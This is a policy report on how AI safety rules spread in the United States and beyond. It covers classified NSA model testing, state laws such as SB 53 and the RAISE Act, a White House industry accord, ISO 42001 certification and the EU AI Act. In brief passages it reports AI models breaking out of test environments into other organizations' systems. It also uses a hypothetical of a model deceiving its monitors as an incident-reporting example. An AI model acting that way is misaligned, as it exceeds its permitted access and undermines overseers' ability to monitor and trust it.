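There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests themselves. If the NSA published its hacking problems, developers could train models on the answers, and the scores would mean much less. The problems might also reveal weaknesses that the government knows about but hasn't fixed. Developers want confidentiality too, because they are handing over unreleased products, and the order provides for protecting their intellectual property.

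These reasons don't apply to everything the government has withheld. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but argues that the government should still publish the kinds of capability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence, and the steps in the NSA director's decision.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Using the research centers would add time and cost, but they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers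 for money. Publishing those criteria would also give NIST back a public role in the program.

Even basic facts remain unknown. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent.)

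### What can spread from a rule nobody can read

A company can't copy an unpublished rule into its policies, and a state legislature can't name one in a safe harbor. A court can't easily use a classified threshold to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The NSA's test therefore can't become a common reference point in most of the ways that NIST's documents did.

The test can still affect companies through the models they use. If a developer makes a model refuse more requests to write attack code because it expects a government review, every customer gets the more cautious model, including security firms unaware of Executive Order 14409. Customers can also face delays. A software company that had planned a launch around GPT-5.6 would have had to wait for the July approval unless it was one of OpenAI's chosen partners.

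Some of these companies want to know the rules. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) backs Protect Democracy's request for a quick court order. Rothrock's firm builds litigation software on AI, and a firm like his can partly protect itself by keeping a second supplier's model ready. That would be a sensible response to the Fable withdrawal, though it wouldn't make either model safer.

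Developers can, however, offer different products to different customers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to approved organizations and Fable 5 to the public, so a government concern can lead to stricter limits in one edition and looser ones in the other. As Bradford's theory predicts, the effects spread less evenly when a developer can separate its customers this way.

The clearinghouse could have the widest reach. If a powerful model finds a flaw in a common web server during the preview, and the clearinghouse gets a patch out before attackers find it, every company that installs the patch is safer, even if it doesn't know what the NSA's threshold is. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

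Developers will also try to guess what the NSA is looking for. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so a developer that wants to avoid a surprise has good reason to spend more on hacking tests before release. It has no similar reason to test for bad medical advice, even though far more of its customers may ask the model medical questions.

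## When does one state's AI law set practice nationwide?

A state's AI law is public, unlike the NSA's classified threshold, so it can spread when other states pass it too or when companies apply it to customers everywhere. Two older data security laws suggest what makes each likely.

### From California's letters to everyone's

In 2002 California passed the country's first general law on data breaches, which took effect in July 2003. A company doing business in the state had to tell residents if an intruder had probably obtained their unencrypted personal data, such as a name with a Social Security number. The duty depended on where the affected person lived, so it applied to these companies wherever they were based.

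ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, discovered that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought people's records from it. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required companies to notify the people affected. Attorneys general elsewhere demanded the same for their own residents, and ChoicePoint wrote to about 110,000 more people.

Other legislatures soon followed, and more than 30 states had a similar law by the end of 2006. The last two, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018. The law was easy to copy because it was short, needed no technical standard and cost a state very little to run. It was also hard to oppose, since a company fighting it in Texas would have had to argue that Texans deserved less warning than Californians. Congress considered national bills from 2005 on but never passed a general one.

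States differ on which data count, how soon notices must go out and whether a low risk of harm excuses them. After a breach, a national company therefore still has to check where each affected person lives, rather than simply apply California's notification law to everyone. The exemption for encrypted data probably changed daily practice more evenly across states, because a company that encrypted its laptops to avoid sending notices to Californians protected its other customers' data too.

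### Ohio offers a defense

Ohio's 2018 safe harbor is voluntary. It gives companies a defense against negligence and similar claims that blame a data breach on poor security. A company can use the defense only if it wrote, maintained and followed a security program based on a framework on the law's list, which includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 and the international ISO 27000 standards. A small company's program can be less extensive than a large one's. The defense doesn't cover claims for breach of contract or actions by regulators.

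The company has to prove that it conformed, which can be difficult. Suppose a payroll firm loses 50,000 records and the employees sue. NIST doesn't certify companies, so each side would probably hire an expert to argue whether the firm's program was close enough to the Cybersecurity Framework. By then the firm has paid for much of the lawsuit. Most breach cases settle or fail on other grounds before that point, which may explain why there is hardly any public evidence of a company winning with Ohio's defense. The defense could still help in settlement talks, where outsiders wouldn't see it.

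Only a few states have followed. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021, and Iowa did so in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages. Texas adopted similar protection in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and only those with at least 100 need a full framework such as NIST's to qualify. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

Breach notification laws spread much faster than safe harbor laws, probably because voters noticed when they weren't sent a notification letter. A safe harbor mainly rewards companies that already have a security program, and few voters would notice if their state didn't have one.

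### The main AI laws in December 2026

California and New York regulate a handful of companies that build the most powerful models, while Texas and Colorado wrote laws that cover far more businesses.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Texas: TRAIGA | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same developers | Nearly anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas | Developers and users of tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters |
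| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Much the same framework; report within 72 hours; register and pay fees | Don't build or use AI with certain harmful intentions | Notices, explanations, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general | Attorney general |
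| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | $20,000 per violation |
| Outside standards | National and international standards and industry best practices, none named | The same | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework | No defense for following a framework |

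### California writes, and New York copies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations is high enough that ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second nonstop, would need about 116 days to reach it. The threshold measures computing power rather than what a model can do, so a developer that builds an equally dangerous model more efficiently could stay below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year.

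A large developer's framework must address *catastrophic risk*. Broadly, this means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice.

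The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The developer normally sends the state a summary of its risk assessments for internally used models every three months. It also can't retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

SB 53 doesn't mention NIST. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could probably comply by explaining that it uses only a few of NIST's ideas.

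But the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company says it will delay any model that scores above 20 percent on a weapons test, and another says it will "consider appropriate safeguards". The attorney general could much more easily show that the first company broke its promise than that the second did.

New York's legislature first passed a bill that differed from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that they then replaced much of the text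 with California's. The original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the final version uses California's revenue test.

California and New York require nearly identical frameworks, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer that writes its framework for New York will probably satisfy California as well.

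The same goes for incident reports. Suppose a developer confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model has deceived its monitors in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York requires a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and California by March 16. The developer has little reason to write two reports, so New York's deadline would in effect apply in California too.

Federal guidance can also become binding under both laws. Each state can designate a federal document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but violating it counts as violating the state law. NIST's voluntary incident practices could gain legal force this way if they were strict enough. There is no public sign that either state has designated a document yet.

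### An AI office inside a financial regulator

New York put its AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT handles registration and incident reports, while the attorney general sues developers that make false statements, fail to file reports or don't follow their own frameworks.

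Some of the RAISE Act's methods resemble financial supervision. A large developer can't operate a covered model in New York without a current disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts. Developers also share the cost of running the DIGIT office, as banks do for their supervisors. However, the act doesn't mention examinations, so DIGIT has no explicit equivalent of a bank examiner.

DIGIT can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, so it may be able to add duties without another vote in the legislature. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act's rulemaking clause mostly covers reporting and publication, so a mandatory switch might need a new law. The office is also small, and it got its first full-time employee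 only in September, less than four months before the law takes effect.

The department has set national practice before. The Federal Trade Commission drew on its 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies when revising the federal rule for lenders and other nonbank financial firms. The department also directly influences companies that use AI. In September it told banks and insurers that powerful new models can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

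Financial regulators also have systems for sharing confidential files across state lines. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using one of these systems for developers' safety reports. Other states could then see the reports New York receives without passing their own reporting laws.

### Texas keeps NIST, and Colorado drops it

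Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes how Texas lawmakers started with a much broader bill on "high-risk" AI than the one they passed. The final law, TRAIGA, prohibits a short list of intentional acts. For example, a company can't build or use AI to encourage suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties.

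Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework, or a similar one, as a safe harbor. The statute is a little narrower because the company must also discover the violation through its own internal review. A company that adopts NIST's headings but never checks its systems could therefore lose the protection.

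TRAIGA is also a weak reason to adopt a framework at all. An employer whose hiring software rejects too many older applicants by accident hasn't intended to discriminate, so it wouldn't need the defense. (It could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.)

Colorado had given NIST's framework a much bigger role. Its 2024 law required companies to use "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and a company could show that care with a risk program consistent with the AI RMF, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Lawmakers repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement removes the duty of care, the risk program and the framework defense, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

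Under the 2024 law, a landlord who uses software to score rental applicants would have needed a program for finding and reducing discrimination. From January 2027, the landlord must instead tell applicants that the software is in use. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) entitles rejected applicants to a plain explanation within 30 days and lets them correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. The software's developer must supply technical documents, including known limitations.

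The frozen-text effect is therefore limited, because a legislature can remove a reference to NIST before companies have to rely on it. Companies may still keep some of what they prepared. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado Legislature Passes Bill to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) advised companies to adapt their risk programs to the new law, because the programs are still useful under rules in California, Illinois and Texas. This is only a law firm's advice, and no one appears to have counted how many companies kept their programs.

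### What developers and other states changed

The practice of publishing safety frameworks predates SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and Meta and xAI had versions out by early 2025. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice.

SB 53 made the frameworks harder to ignore. A large developer now has to publish one, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its older voluntary policy alongside it. A company with two documents can put a bolder promise in the voluntary one, although SB 53 still prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

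In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before California's SB 53, a dispute like this would mainly have been about the company's reputation, but now it could lead to a fine. There is no public sign that the state has fined any developer under the law.

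These duties also reach beyond California because a developer can't easily publish a safety framework that only Californians can read, and it rarely trains a separate model for one state. In Bradford's terms, the practice is non-divisible. The confidential reports to the state don't have the same reach, since customers elsewhere never see them.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law modeled on those of California and New York (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). About a fifth of Americans live in the three states. A developer has the same safety team for all of its customers, so a weakness found in an Illinois audit could lead to improvements in a model used in Ohio.

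Colorado's 2024 approach spread poorly compared with California's. Texas abandoned its broad bill, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one in 2025, and then Colorado repealed its own law. These measures would have covered thousands of ordinary employers, landlords and lenders, who had much more to lose than to gain from a vague duty. The California model covers a few rich companies that were already doing part of what it requires.

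A strict state rule can also lead a company to withhold a product. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law requires companies to get consent before collecting face data and lets people sue. Google sells its Nest cameras across the country but doesn't offer their face-recognition feature in Illinois, and Sony wouldn't sell its Aibo robot dog there. Both companies could exclude one state cheaply. No major developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a model from California over SB 53. Blocking about 39 million people would cost far more than publishing the framework the law requires.

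### Insurance regulators agree on one text

Insurance regulators can spread an AI rule across states without one state leading. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners published a model bulletin in 2023 that explains how existing laws on unfair trade practices apply to AI. Because it relies on existing laws, a state's insurance commissioner can issue it without a vote in the legislature. By late 2025 about two dozen states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it, mostly with few changes. New York and Colorado have their own insurance rules on AI.

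The bulletin tells an insurer to keep a written program for its AI systems, covering who is responsible, how staff test the systems and how the insurer checks its vendors. It also lists records a regulator may request. An insurer licensed in 40 states will probably write one program for all of them, since the regulators that adopted the bulletin will ask for much the same documents.

The bulletin refers to version 1.0 of NIST's AI RMF but doesn't require insurers to use it, so the reference mainly publicizes the framework. The bulletin also encourages insurers to seek audit rights and a promise to cooperate with regulators in their vendor contracts. This may have more effect, because a software company that accepts those terms for one insurer can offer them to the next. There is little public evidence of how often vendors agree, or whether insurers test their models more carefully as a result.

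### Is the patchwork a real burden?

Businesses object that each state adds its own definitions, notices and deadlines. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that Colorado's draft rules go beyond the statute and differ needlessly from other federal and state rules. It also objects that Colorado hasn't published a numerical estimate of what the rules will cost, and that companies may not see the final rules until shortly before January 1. The attorney general has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise doesn't bind him.

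The complaint about timing is fair, because a small lender can't design a human review process in a few weeks without knowing what counts as meaningful review. EPIC reports that consumer groups wanted stronger rules at the same stage, so it would be hard to write a final version that satisfies both sides.

The burden of complying with several states' laws is much easier to exaggerate for the largest developers. California's and New York's laws have nearly the same text, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to send an extra report. It can also follow the strictest rule on each subject: New York's deadline, California's whistleblower protection and Illinois's audit. These three laws mostly add to each other. Costs would rise quickly if states began to contradict one another, for instance if one required a safeguard that another banned.

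An employer that hires in several places may have to give one kind of notice in Colorado, follow California's privacy rules on automated decisions, comply with Illinois's law on AI in employment, and pay for an audit under New York City's hiring law. Hiring software can show different notices in different places, so a company can often do only the minimum each state requires, but it has to keep track of all the rules.

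State officials reply that they would rather have a federal law but can't wait for one. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been "unwilling", according to Dougherty. Some developers take a similar position. Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported SB 53 early while preferring a consistent federal approach.

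The history of breach notification laws supports the states on this point. If they had waited for Congress in 2005, most Americans might still have no general right to be told when their data is breached. But the history also gives businesses some support, because more than twenty years later companies still need a lawyer to work out which version of the notice to send.

### Washington tries to stop the states

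In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA while the ban was still pending. In a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas HB 149 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), he wrote that if the ban became law, he would tell state agencies to protect their federal funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

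President Trump then tried an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states that didn't comply, GovTech reports. It didn't stop Illinois or New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt state law. The privacy group EPIC makes this argument and has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

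The federal government can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution, but the law's nationwide effects alone may not be enough to strike it down. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

Opponents of state AI laws have come closest to success in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 law in April 2026, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague, CFO Dive reports. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Lawmakers repealed the law about two weeks later.

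The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal but didn't start it. In October 2025, two months before Trump's order, Colorado's governor set up a group to rework the law. The group published its proposal in mid-March, before xAI sued, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon say the legislature adopted it almost word for word. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that in July the Trump administration was still citing the repealed law in a proposal against state rules.

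Congress tried again in June 2026 with a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. Roll Call also quotes a safety group's objection that the plan does too little about advanced AI. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

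A law like that would most directly threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, because they regulate developers. SB 53 already gives way to federal preemption and to any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it. Developers would probably keep their published frameworks, since most are older than the state laws, but the state fines and the 72-hour deadline would end unless Congress replaced them.

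Congress had not passed a general preemption law by early December. The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, which makes preemption without federal safety duties much less likely. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the technology industry group Chamber of Progress has asked the new Congress to set such duties. President Trump would still have to sign any such bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. The RAISE Act and Colorado's new law take effect on January 1, two days before the new members' terms begin.

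## Do industry pledges, international standards or European law fill the gap?

The default may not come from an American public body, because companies can take their AI rules from elsewhere. The main alternatives are an industry pledge, an international standard, European law and insurance. By December 2026 none of them had become the default for ordinary American companies. The international standard had started to spread through at least one very large buyer, and European law had the most influence over the companies that build the most powerful models.

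### A pledge with dates but no penalties

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The text is about a page long and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, each described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It gives no dates, but the signatories agreed on some with the White House's AI task force on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

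| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep them from breaking into other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | December 31, 2026 |
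| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

This timetable is the main thing the signatories have produced together since September. Its order is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. Each company also writes its own standards. Suppose one company's standard says that no model may reach the internet from a test environment, and another's says that staff must review any such case within a week. If a model reaches the internet at both companies, the first has failed its standard, but the second can still pass by reviewing the case in time. The example is realistic, since Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models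 getting into other organizations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own.

The accord also doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favorable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the gap is real. Accountants have had rules against auditing their own work for decades.

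Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement before the text came out. An auditor can refuse to approve a company's controls, but the terms made public so far don't require the company to then publish the report or delay a model. Of the four layers, only the board committee would normally have the power to stop a release, and its members are directors of the company they oversee. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, so this layer may change little there.

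The government has some informal leverage. Its task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and it can keep calling the companies in to ask about progress. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). All six companies saw the Commerce Department use export controls against Anthropic in June. A developer might keep its promises for fear of similar treatment, though the accord doesn't mention such a penalty.

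There is a reasonable argument for starting with a pledge. The signatories set dates within about nine weeks, while the Defense Department has apparently spent almost a year without publishing the AI security terms that Congress ordered. The accord also mentions that future laws or regulations might codify its measures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

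The record of earlier pledges is mixed. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. In 2025 researchers used public evidence to score 16 of the companies, which received about half of the available points on average. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not check, and companies faced no consequences for low scores.

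State law could make the accord partly enforceable if a signatory includes its promise of an outside audit in the safety framework California requires. But the risk of a fine is also a reason to leave the promise out.

The accord covers only companies that build frontier models, so it contains no guidance for their customers, such as hospitals, on how to choose or test a system.

### What an ISO 42001 auditor checks

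ISO/IEC 42001 does apply to those customers, because it covers companies that use AI as well as those that sell it. Two standards organizations based in Geneva published it in December 2023. Unlike NIST's AI RMF, it is a standard that companies can be certified against. CEPA, a policy institute, calls it "AI's first global trust mark" and lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders.

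The standard describes a *management system*, meaning how a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, records decisions, monitors results and responds to problems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, first decides what the certificate will cover, perhaps only that product. It then goes through the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A and writes a *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the controls it will use and justifies leaving out the others.

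The standards organizations don't inspect anyone, so the company hires a private certification body. The auditor reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its written procedures. If the procedures call for a bias test before each release, the auditor can ask for the results from recent releases. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

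An employer can't learn from the certificate how often the software wrongly rejects older applicants. The auditor checks that the company has a process for finding and handling these errors, but the company decides what error rate it will accept. The certificate also gives no information about a chatbot that the company left out of its scope.

Buyers can have trouble learning even what the certificate covers. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) advises them to ask for the certificate number, the Statement of Applicability, and the date the certifier was accredited for this standard. Tesseract sells this kind of checking, but the advice is sensible because the rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out only in July 2025, about 19 months after companies could start buying certificates. Before then, accreditation bodies had to rely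 on more general requirements.

NIST has published a table matching the AI RMF to the standard, which should help companies that already follow the framework. Tesseract counted 281 links in the table and found that none led to the standard's 38 controls. Most led to the guidance on how to carry out those controls, so a company can usually work out which control is meant. The table also refers to the final draft of the standard instead of the published edition.

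### Few certificates, but one important buyer

Nobody seems to have a good count of certified companies. NovelVista, which sells training, puts the number at about 350 organizations worldwide by mid-2026, citing unnamed "industry compilations". That is weak evidence, but BSI (2026) also described the number as small in April, even though it is a certification body and has good reason to make the standard sound popular. By comparison, tens of thousands of organizations hold certificates for ISO 27001, the older information security standard.

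Even if the true number is several times higher, ISO 42001 isn't a default in the United States. It may still become one among companies that sell AI to large businesses, because some of those customers can insist on it.

Microsoft has gone furthest in public. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier that provides AI systems to get independent assurance that it meets Microsoft's AI requirements. The supplier can pay an assessor to check it against those requirements or submit an ISO 42001 certificate. The rule covers companies that develop AI and companies that run somebody else's AI for Microsoft.

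Suppose a small firm uses another developer's model to write subtitles for Microsoft's training videos. If the firm chooses an assessor, it has to fix every problem before the assessor signs the letter, whereas the Defense Department would let the machine shop close some of its gaps after winning a contract. If the firm misses its deadline, Microsoft's purchasing tools mark it as noncompliant and block new orders.

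Microsoft can therefore refuse a supplier without an inspector or a court, because its software won't let an employee place the order. The White House has no such way to refuse a signatory of its accord. The subtitle firm also has a reason to choose the certificate over a letter about Microsoft's requirements, because it can show the certificate to other customers, who would have little use for the letter.

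However, the rule is still Microsoft's own, and the ISO certificate is one way to satisfy it. There is no public count of other buyers that require the certificate. Laws do little to push companies toward it either. Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, would have accepted ISO 42001 as an alternative to NIST's framework. ISO also charges for its text, while NIST's is free, which matters to a small company that only wants to know what good practice is.

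### Which parts of the European AI Act apply

European law lets regulators order a product off the market, which a buyer cannot do. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems or models in the EU. It also covers some companies outside the EU whose systems produce results that people use there. It does not apply to an American company with no European business.

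The duties start at different times, and lawmakers have postponed the ones that would affect the most companies.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI for banned purposes, such as social scoring | Anyone who sells or uses such a system | February 2, 2025 |
| Document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; models already on sale then have until August 2, 2027 |
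| Test for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same dates |
| Tell people when they are talking to a machine, and label deepfakes | Developers and users of such systems | August 2, 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | Developers of generative systems | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
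| Manage risk, check data and allow human oversight in areas such as hiring and credit | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems | Postponed from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027 |
| Meet similar duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly manufacturers | Postponed from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028 |

The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if training it took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models.

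Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little record yet of how it will use them.

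### What filled the gap when Europe's standards ran late

The AI Act's high-risk duties are broad, and lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the details. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, to write standards on ten subjects by April 30, 2025. They published the first in July 2026, almost 15 months late. According to CEPA, it explains how the developer of a high-risk system should organize and document its quality controls. Once the Commission formally recognizes the standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet that part of the law. Other subjects, such as data quality and human oversight, still had no finished standard that summer.

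Europe's late standards are a useful comparison for NIST because they also left companies waiting for a technical body to finish a text. No other institution in Europe stepped in with detailed rules for high-risk AI. The law allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards were late, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay instead, and lawmakers agreed to one. An employer in Paris that uses AI to rank applicants therefore doesn't have to meet the law's duties for high-risk AI until December 2027, though data protection and discrimination law already cover much of what it does.

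ISO 42001 filled a small part of the gap. CEPA describes companies turning to it for lack of clear government rules, and quotes an executive at Synthesia, a London AI video company, who said standards gave it "structure". The ISO standard helps a company manage AI in general, while the European standard addresses specific legal duties toward the people a system might harm. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small vendor.

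The Commission did find a substitute that covers the most powerful models, a *code of practice* for general-purpose AI that it published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the law. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a third on safety and security that applies only to the most powerful models.

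A developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four main kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation of people. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before releasing the model in Europe. In many cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. If someone steals the model's weights, the developer has five days to report the theft.

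OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The law still applies to Meta, which must show its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had therefore promised Europe something similar more than a year before they promised Trump outside evaluation in September 2026. The accord may add more at Meta than at those four companies.

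### Do Americans get the European version?

A developer that tests a model to satisfy the code usually sells the same model in the United States, so American customers benefit from any fixes it makes before release. They can also read the summary of the training data that the developer must publish, but they don't normally see the full report to the AI Office. This is roughly what Bradford's theory predicts when a company can't cheaply divide its product between markets.

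It's harder to show that the code changed what these developers do. Several already had safety frameworks, which California now requires. If a developer runs a new biological weapons test in 2026, an outsider can't easily tell whether it did so because of the code, California law or its own staff's concerns.

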